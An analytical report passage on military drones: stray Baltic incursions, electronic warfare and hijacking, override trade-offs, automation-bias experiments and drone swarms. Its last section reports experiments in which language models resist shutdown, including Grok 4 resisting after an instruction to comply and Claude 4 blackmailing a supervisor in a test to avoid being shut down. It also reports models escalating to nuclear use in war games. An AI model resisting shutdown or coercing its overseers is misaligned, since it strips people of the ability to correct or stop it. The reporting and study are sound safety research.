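The incidents continued into the autumn. In October a drone damaged a moving car in Lithuania without hurting the person inside, and Ukraine apologised and suggested that Russian electronic warfare was responsible, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). In November at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). Lithuania's president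 said, however, that a drone shot down over his country in September was Russian, and he thought Ukrainian interference had sent it there, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026).

Kyiv and the Baltic governments agree that most of the stray drones were Ukrainian. The interference is also well established. In May 2026, Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, and university researchers had traced Baltic interference to two sites in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, according to C4ISRNET (2026). It is much less clear whether Russia meant to send the drones into NATO countries.

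Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports a Ukrainian spokesman's claim that Kyiv had intelligence showing Russia diverted the drones deliberately, though Kyiv has not made it public. A senior Swedish military source said Ukraine flew its drones close to the border on purpose because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* says claims of systematic Russian redirection are probably exaggerated, since few of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia went astray. On the public evidence, Russia's defences more likely diverted most of the stray drones by accident. But Russia has known since at least March that its interference can send armed drones into neighbouring countries.

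That knowledge matters legally. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* argues that Russia violated Baltic sovereignty, whether or not it meant to, because its interference helped cause the incursions. In its analysis, whether Russia also used force against those states depends on whether it acted with intent or wilfully disregarded a foreseeable risk.

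The same article raises the possibility that jamming cut off a drone carrying AI targeting software, which then mistook the Latvian depot for a similar Russian one. Ukraine blames diversion by electronic warfare, and no public evidence shows what software the drone carried. Even if the software did make this mistake, nobody deliberately disguised the depot. Russia does use visual deception, but the clearest recent example is meant to fool people. It has fitted mock air-to-air missiles to Shahed attack drones to frighten Ukrainian pilots and distract interceptor crews, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*.

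A government can also use interference as an excuse, because a radar track can show where a drone went without showing whether an enemy, a fault or its own commander sent it there. *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026) reports that when about two dozen Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Poland and the European Union called it deliberate, while NATO's secretary general was more cautious. Specialists told AP that a deliberate incursion was highly possible, although one warned that intent was difficult to judge without hard evidence (*NATO's first battle with Russian drones inside its own borders*).

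### Turning an armed drone on its owner

Capturing a drone or pushing it off course is much easier than using it to attack the army that launched it. Ukrainian soldiers have taken over a Russian quadcopter in flight and landed it. A Russian war correspondent filmed it leaving, and The Insider's *The AFU intercept quadcopter launched by the Russian military* reported his account. His account is fairly good evidence because it comes from the side that lost the drone. Some Shaheds may also have landed after being spoofed, according to Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025).

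Ankel's *Russian soldiers captured a Ukrainian exploding drone* relays a more dramatic claim from the Kyiv Post. A source in Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian soldiers hacked the drone and landed it, and that it blew up and killed them while they were photographing it. The claim rests on one unnamed source from a country at war, and even if true, it does not show a hijacked drone being used against its owners.

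Armies can reuse drones they recover on the ground. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, described a Russian bomber drone that may have been a captured Ukrainian one with a new antenna. Poland and Lithuania warned in the summer of 2026 that Russia might attack them with captured Ukrainian drones. Such an attack would be serious, but it would resemble firing a captured rifle, because the owner would have lost control when the enemy captured the drone, before technicians made it work for someone else.

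None of these cases involves an enemy seizing an armed drone in flight and attacking its owner's forces with it. The closest case is Ukraine's reported ability to push Shaheds back into Russian airspace, where they could hit something by chance. A real case may have been kept secret, since an army that could do this would not want its enemy to fix the weakness. But such cases are likely to be rare, because full takeover is difficult and an enemy gets most of the benefit by making the drone miss.

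### The override trade-off

A remote override lets a commander stop a drone when a school bus appears beside the target. An enemy can also send false commands through the override's channel, or jam it so that the override fails. An army can remove the channel by making the drone autonomous after launch, but then nobody can call off the strike.

Some invented numbers help to compare the two dangers. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, and in 20 cases something changes after launch that would make a careful operator cancel the attack. Suppose also that enemies manage to hijack three drones through the control link, and that each hijacking causes one wrongful strike. If the link works 60 percent of the time, operators prevent 12 wrongful strikes and the link causes three, so the override is clearly worth having. If heavy jamming leaves the link working only 10 percent of the time, operators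 prevent two and the link still causes three. In general, the override reduces wrongful strikes if

*p* × *a* > *h*,

where *p* is the share of missions that need cancelling, *a* is the chance that the link works at that moment, and *h* is the share of missions that an enemy hijacks. In this example the link must work at least 15 percent of the time to break even.

Nobody outside the armed forces knows the real values of *a* and *h*. But public sources report a great deal of jamming and no confirmed case of an enemy turning a hijacked armed drone on its owner, which suggests that *a* is often low and *h* is very small. An override may therefore not work when someone needs it, and this is a stronger argument against including one than the fear of hijacking.

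Designers can also limit what an intruder can do through a drone's control link. If the link accepts only an order to abort, an enemy who forges that order can stop the attack but cannot choose a new target. The army loses a strike, and civilians are no worse off unless the falling drone hits them. A link that also accepts new targets is more useful to the commander but far more dangerous if an enemy takes control of it.

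A drone without a control link is still vulnerable to interference. An enemy can mislead it about its position or disguise a target, and malware can reach it through the computers that load its mission. The White Sands helicopter would probably have hit the ground if it had been fully autonomous.

Russia has added a remote-control link to at least one long-range weapon. In September 2025, Ukrainians recovered an undamaged jet-powered Geran-3 with a camera, a live video feed and a modem that allowed remote control, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine recovers Russia’s undamaged Geran-3 jet kamikaze drone*. Earlier drones of this family flew to coordinates stored before launch. Whoever added the link evidently thought a live operator's advantages outweighed the extra exposure to jamming and hijacking.

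### Comparing the remedies

No single technical remedy deals with every kind of interference. The table compares five of them.

| Remedy | Eavesdropping | Jammed control link | False satellite position | Forged commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and sender checks | Prevents it | No help | Helps only if the satellite signal is protected too | Prevents them unless the enemy has the keys |
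| Navigation without satellites | No help | Drone stays on course without its operator | Prevents or reduces the error | No help |
| Preset lost-link behaviour | No help | Determines what the drone does next | Can fail if the plan relies on position | No help |
| Self-deactivation | No help | Limits the harm | A timer can work; a boundary may not | Helps if the enemy cannot switch it off |
| Fibre-optic cable | Very hard to intercept | No radio link to jam | Operator can notice and correct it | No radio channel for an intruder |

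Encryption would have stopped insurgents in Iraq from watching drone video with $26 software. Its main drawback is the administrative work of getting the right keys to every unit at the right time. Encryption does not prevent jamming, so an army that relies on it alone can still lose contact with its drones when an enemy drowns out the signal with noise.

According to C4ISRNET, Ukraine's newer long-range drones carry antennas that filter out spoofed signals, as well as cameras and inertial sensors, which track the drone's own movements. Inertial errors build up over a long flight, and cameras need recognisable ground below, so they don't help over open sea. Better navigation should mean that fewer drones stray into Lithuania, but it also lets a drone continue for hundreds of kilometres after its operator has lost contact, especially when combined with terminal guidance.

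Preset behaviour is cheap, but its value depends on the instruction. A drone flying to Ust-Luga could, for example, compare its satellite position with its inertial estimate and turn out to sea if the two differ by more than 20 kilometres. This would protect Estonia, but Russia could then make the drone ditch by creating a larger error. An instruction to carry on regardless would remove that weakness but leave Estonia at risk.

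Self-deactivation, which the draft text in Geneva also addresses, disarms a weapon after a set time or outside a set area. Spoofing can defeat the area limit, because a drone with a false position may leave the area without disarming. A timer avoids this problem if the drone keeps its own clock, but an enemy can also falsify the time supplied by satellites. A drone with a disarmed warhead can still fall on someone.

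Fibre-optic cable comes closest to resolving the trade-off. The drone unwinds a thin glass thread that carries the operator's commands and returns video. The drone needs no radio link, so the operator can watch and abort until the last moment, even under heavy jamming. Zvenyhorodskyi notes that Russia has equipped many attack drones with such cables to get round Ukrainian electronic warfare.

The cable restricts these drones' range and movement. Its steeply rising cost limits how far they can fly, according to C4ISRNET. The spool adds weight, and the cable can snag or break, cutting the drone's control link.

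An operator who keeps control of a drone through a secure link can still use it carelessly. In 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian regional official said that Russian drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, covered all the roads into Kostyantynivka, Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. The official said this made it difficult to deliver humanitarian and medical aid.

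## Experiments on people who supervise weapons

To find out how well operators use the chance to stop a drone's attack when the control link works, researchers have given volunteers simulated targets and advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong. Most of these experiments test for automation bias. A person may act on bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Errors of commission are the main risk for someone in the loop, and errors of omission for someone on the loop.

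### Retargeting a missile

In the early 2000s the U.S. Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. One strike might involve up to 128 missiles, so a controller would need software to find those that could reach a newly discovered target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the software should also recommend which missile to send.

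The participants were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, who had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz. Each student solved two retargeting problems on paper. One came with a plain table of missiles and targets, while the other added symbols ranking the possible missiles. The ranking was wrong for half of the students, because they had received intelligence that the computer's algorithm could not take into account.

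Students decided faster with the ranking. It made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. If errors in the ranking had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one in 40 experiments.

The test used students and a paper table, so its results may not apply to sailors in a warship's control room. The problems with a wrong ranking also contained an extra fact to weigh, which may have made them harder, and Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish the cause of the errors. But the students made these errors when they knew something the computer did not, and such knowledge is one of the main reasons for keeping a person in the loop when weapons are used. The designers left recommendations out of their next prototype. Its software would list every missile that could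 reach the target, and the controller would choose.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They practised five times with feedback and then had ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

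People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The figure for the most knowledgeable group is the least certain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions correctly.

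These rates measure how often advice changed someone's mind, including when the advice was right. Many participants also had good reason to want help, since on average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Those who got all five right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

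In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in one of the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The paper calls this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

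The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly and the public only 52 percent, so the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become familiar. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but other differences could still explain it. The cadets were also answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, without the danger of combat.

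### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the stakes feel more serious by first showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally" and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

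In the laboratory, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. Another 423 American adults took part online with one of three animated robots. The robots could not analyse the pictures. They agreed with participants half the time and disagreed the other half, whether or not the participants were right.

| Result | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
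|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's physical presence had no detectable effect on these decisions, and its appearance had little. People changed their identification in 65.1 percent of disagreements even with a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

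Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. It tests whether people remember if a photograph carried a tick or a squiggle, whereas an imagery analyst can usually look at the image again. The experiment is better evidence of how uncertain people respond when a confident-sounding machine contradicts them, which can also happen to an analyst with a blurred picture.

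### When following the machine is reasonable

The participants were wrong to trust this robot, but that does not mean they were being foolish. Suppose a person identifies 72 percent of targets correctly and believes that the robot identifies 90 percent. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the robot is right when they disagree is

(0.90 × 0.28) / (0.90 × 0.28 + 0.10 × 0.72) = 78 percent.

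Changing the answer then makes sense. If the robot is right only half the time, the chance falls to 28 percent and the person should ignore the robot. The right response depends on the robot's accuracy, which nobody had told the participants.

Participants could hardly have worked out the robot's accuracy during the experiment. A robot with 90 percent accuracy would disagree with them in about a third of cases, while this one disagreed in half. But with only 12 cases, even the accurate robot would have about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing in six or more. A soldier using a new targeting program for the first time has the same difficulty, especially if nobody later reports whether the targets were real.

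### People who reject correct advice

People also ignore correct advice from machines, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds, or about 524, should have come with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

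Other evidence of distrust is less open to this objection. Among cadets, those who disagreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, whereas among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 points. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. But their written explanations may not show how much the advice influenced them, because someone who changes an answer after hearing a robot may sincerely believe the new answer was their own idea.

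Kahn and colleagues also describe the *Vincennes* shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the computer's correct identification of an airliner. The official investigation supports only the narrower claim that the crew misread accurate data.

Because both errors occur, soldiers need to know when their equipment is likely to be wrong. Telling them to distrust it would not solve the problem, because an air-defence crew that doubted every warning would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but would also let more missiles through.

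### Long watches

All these experiments asked participants to make a decision every few seconds or minutes, but much of supervising a drone is waiting. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators, who missed faint signals on long watches. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a dial and reported the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

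People find it harder to catch a machine's mistakes when the machine is reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a drone selects a wrong target once in every 50 shifts. Its supervisor will probably check the screen for dozens of shifts without finding an error, then have a few seconds to catch one. Reducing the error rate to once in 500 shifts would prevent most mistakes, but give the supervisor even less practice at catching the rest.

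The aircraft test and the robot experiment measured errors of commission, because participants always had to give an answer and then received advice to consider. They therefore can't show how often this kind of supervision fails. To measure errors of omission, researchers would need to have people watch for hours and check whether they noticed a mistake that triggered no alarm.

### How many vehicles can one person manage?

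A supervisor with several drones is less likely to be bored but has less attention for each. Engineers call the number of robots that one person can manage the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work effectively without attention. The time an operator then needs to check the robot and give it new instructions is its interaction time. A common formula is

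fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a drone can search for 90 seconds by itself and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The operator can attend to six other drones during those 90 seconds, so the fan-out is 90/15 + 1 = 7.

This assumes that the drones need attention one after another, with no gaps or clashes. In practice, two may need help at once, so one must wait. If waiting adds an average of 15 seconds to the interaction time, the fan-out falls from 7 to 90/30 + 1 = 4.

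Researchers have used several versions of this idea. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used robots' tolerance of neglect to estimate the largest team one person could handle and predict how well it would perform. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases its equation on activity time, which is how long a robot can keep working before it needs a new command. *Fan-Out Revisited*, by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), claims that its new model is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time. Fan-outs reported in practice range from a single robot that needs two or three people to 12 to 16 robots for one operator.

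The simple formula works best when the robots' tasks are independent. It suits a drone group under attack poorly, because jamming or gunfire can make every drone need attention at once. The formula also measures how many drones a person can keep busy, which may be more than the number whose attacks they can supervise. With seven drones, each receives attention for 15 seconds in every 105. If a bus stops beside one drone's target at a random moment, there is a six in seven chance that the operator is looking at another drone.

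Turning the formula round shows how long each drone would have to work alone for one person to manage a larger group.

| Drones per operator | Time each must work alone, if a check takes 15 seconds | Share of the operator's attention for each drone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 seconds | 25% |
| 7 | 90 seconds | 14% |
| 20 | 4 minutes 45 seconds | 5% |
| 150 | about 37 minutes | 0.7% |

### Commanding a swarm

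The bottom row of the table corresponds to a real trial in OFFSET, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. OFFSET tested swarms of robots at urban training ranges roughly every six months. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), one of the programme's last field experiments examined whether a single operator could command more than 150 autonomous vehicles in tactical manoeuvres.

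The team fielded its large swarms by giving them objectives for the mission and leaving the vehicles' software to work out much of the detail, so the operator did not attend to each vehicle in turn. A person can give one order to 150 vehicles almost as quickly as to one. The number of vehicles a person can check individually therefore does not firmly limit the size of a swarm, but it does limit how closely the person can follow what each vehicle is doing.

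Objects were also easier to recognise in the trials than they would be in battle. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an OFFSET simulator that showed users the vehicles' positions, their battery levels and the objects they had found. Printed codes identified those objects as civilians, medics or buildings. Users could decide where to send the swarm without having to judge from an unclear image whether a person was armed.

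The OFFSET experiments suggest that one person may be able to command a very large swarm in manoeuvres. If its vehicles were armed and chose their own targets, that person could decide the purpose and area of an attack but could not examine most of the individual strikes. An infantry captain also gives one order to more than a hundred people without approving each shot, but those soldiers can recognise a surrender or question an order that no longer makes sense.

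### What improves supervision

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the cadets' results are consistent with it helping. Horowitz and Kahn's results for people who had done poorly during practice are too. When these people changed an answer on an AI's advice, the change was an improvement about 50 percent of the time among those with the least AI background, rising to nearly 70 percent among those with the most. Neither result comes from an experiment that trained one group and left another untrained, so the size of any benefit from training is unknown.

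There is more direct evidence on how to design the display. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on an aircraft. Pilots who got correct advice from a computer did better than those who got none, but pilots who got wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless a decision aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and leave the pilot to choose the response. For a drone operator, this might mean showing an object's temperature, speed and distance from the nearest house, without a red box marked "target". The drawback is that the operator takes longer to decide, and armies usually want the software for its speed.

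*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent, especially in systems that will receive upgrades, and clearly telling existing users about any changes. This matters for drone software that changes every few weeks, because operators may have formed their habits on an earlier version.

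Telling people about a machine's limits can help if the information is specific. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Matched members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. In the robot experiment, participants were told at the start that the robot could make mistakes, but most still changed their answers when it disagreed. A general warning does little to help someone judge a particular photograph. A test result such as "wrong about one tractor in five after dusk" would be more useful, although none of these experiments tested this.

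More time probably helps too, but only if people have something to check, and the evidence is mixed. In the aircraft test, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could combine less time with a hidden wing or tail, so the effect of time alone is unclear. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected missile-strike planners to rely more on automation when short of time. Participants did use it more often, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. In the robot experiment, people could study the final photograph for as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot, because looking longer could not reveal the missing symbol.

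Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in both the robot and aircraft experiments recorded their own answers before receiving advice, and in the robot experiment most reversed them anyway. Recording a first answer may be more useful for monitoring supervision. An army could add known errors to its exercises, as airports add images of fake weapons to luggage scans, and count how many its officers notice at first but then approve.

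### What a rule requiring approval would achieve

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 950 valid and 50 mistaken. An officer sees the same pictures as the program and, like the students in the laboratory, judges 72 percent of them correctly without help. If she relies entirely on her own judgment, she will stop 36 of the 50 mistaken strikes but also refuse 266 valid ones. If she approves everything, she will stop none of the mistaken strikes. A commander whose troops are under fire is unlikely to accept losing 266 valid strikes, so the officer will come under pressure to approve more.

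Both policies would satisfy a rule that required only that a human approve each attack. That person's approval would add much more if they had information that the program lacked, such as a second camera angle or a recent report from troops nearby, and time to use it. Even that may not be enough if the screen already shows a recommended answer, as the missile-retargeting experiment suggests.

Approval still identifies a person who must answer for the decision, and it may protect civilians more than the overall figures suggest. In both robot experiments, people who had first identified a target as civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified an enemy. They seemed more reluctant to follow the robot's advice when it meant killing than when it meant holding fire. That reluctance may not last through months of combat, or if the approval screen has no step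 for officers to enter their own opinion first.

A stronger rule would specify what the officer must know, how long she must have and how often she must catch deliberate errors in testing. Under the draft text discussed in Geneva in May 2025, states should mitigate automation bias as far as possible, but without such a test it would be hard to tell whether a state had done so. The rule would also be expensive because it would require more officers. The officer described earlier received 180 proposals in half an hour. If each needed one minute of proper attention, she could examine 30 of them, and the army would need five more officers for the rest.

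## Experiments with AI systems in military and shutdown tests

An operator who spots a mistake in time can stop it only if the machine obeys. No weapon in the public accident record has been shown to have resisted its operators, so evidence about this fourth route to lost control comes mainly from experiments. Most of these experiments use large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write plans. Developers call such a model an agent when they connect it to other software so that it can carry out tasks. War games test how these models make military decisions, and shutdown tests check whether they stop when ordered to.

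### Early war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional countries over 14 days. In each simulation, one language model played all eight countries. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

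No model significantly de-escalated in any scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. After a calm start, nuclear strikes made up only 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, but the eight countries took nearly 600 actions per game, so that averaged 1.2 strikes per game. The worst results came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the extra training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear strike. Such strikes made up about 7 percent of its actions, or roughly 20 per game.

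The contrast between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this extra training matters a great deal. But the descriptions gave the countries conflicting goals, and Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive. They present the work as an illustration of the risk and do not claim to have measured how a deployed system would behave.

In a second experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people. They divided 214 national-security experts into 48 teams. In their game, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating teams of experts.

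GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon work fully automatically, so a model can resemble human experts on most choices and still differ on the most important ones. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose both actions, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis. This may be because that priority came third, after protecting American lives and limiting damage to the ships.

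The models also played their human characters badly, making much the same choices for teams of pacifists as for teams of "aggressive sociopaths". The human experts had a weakness too, since neither the weapon's stated accuracy nor its crew's training significantly changed their decisions.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 18 games against one another and three against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

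In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 16 games (76 percent), at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. In the only game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
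| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, deliberately |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both by accident |

The simulation included accidents by design. To imitate miscommunication and technical failure, it replaced a nuclear-level move with a more violent one 5 to 15 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 twice chose a severe action short of all-out war, and both times an accident escalated it to all-out war. At a 10 percent risk per move, a side that makes ten nuclear-level moves has about a 65 percent chance of at least one accident, so a model that always stops just short of catastrophe is still dangerous.

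GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have judged it cautious.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, had already noticed this pattern. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, as quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

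Payne's rules may have encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions for some scenarios also warned that an opportunity might not come again. The rules did not force models to escalate. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, but it lost all four of those it played against other models. No people played under the same rules, so the 95 percent rate cannot be compared with a human one. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern and that the scenarios are artificial.

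Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models but little evidence of how human leaders would act in a crisis. They find the escalation unsurprising because the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Models learn from these texts but not from the private meetings in which officials express doubts. The problem also predates language models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, nuclear use in war games went up when the U.S. military first replaced human players with computer models.

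The objection is sound for human crises, but it does not reassure an army that plans to use the models themselves. A model's recommendation to escalate is just as dangerous if the model learned it from its training texts.

Still, the models that escalated in the war games were pursuing their assigned goal of winning, not disobeying. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped the use of deception, but they were deceiving an opponent in a game that allowed it. This does not show that a model would deceive its own commander. The war games are better evidence that weak human supervision is dangerous.

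### Orders to shut down

Palisade Research, an American group that studies the risks of AI, tested in 2025 whether AI models would resist being shut down. It gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. It counted a model as resisting if the model still managed to answer later problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's request told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when it was also told to comply even if this interrupted the task, and in 2 percent when it was told that allowing shutdown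 took priority over any other instruction.

A rate of 2 percent, though low for a chatbot, is high for a weapon. If each of 200 drones had an independent 2 percent chance of ignoring a recall, four would ignore it on average, and the chance that at least one did would be 98 percent.

The models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's request, according to an account of a small replication published by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before anyone uses it. An army would probably put a permanent rule about recalls there.

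Palisade Research later ran a similar test with a robot dog, described in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. A language model controlled the robot as it patrolled a room and could see through its camera. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the robot down. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not end it.

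The experiment shows that a language model's resistance to shutdown can carry over to a physical machine, but ten trials are too few to establish how often. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The robot was also unarmed, and its task was harmless.

A test of Anthropic's Claude 4 was closer to Colonel Hamilton's story, because the model acted against a person. Thorstad recounts that it read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was invented around one obvious piece of blackmail material, so it cannot show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

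### Conflicting instructions or a drive to continue

Researchers disagree about why the models resist. One explanation is that they are trying to follow conflicting instructions, since the user asked them to solve all the maths problems and a shutdown would leave some unsolved. Google DeepMind researchers found support for this. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained exactly how to comply. The models complied even when told that the system would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one. The BlueDot Impact replication used similar wording and also found full compliance in 100 runs of one OpenAI model. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that result is still compatible with a true resistance rate of up to 3 percent.

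The other explanation is that the models have some tendency to keep themselves running. Palisade suggested that this might be a "survival drive" and that the final stages of training might cause it. It found that models resisted more often when told they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that surviving is a useful step towards many goals, which would explain the tendency without any fear of death. Omohundro made the same argument about the chess robot.

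The psychologist Peter J. Marshall compares such behaviour with a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low. The vacuum does this because its designers built it to, and nobody concludes that it wants to live. In his account, summarised in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, it is still unclear why some models resisted even after researchers gave shutdown priority.

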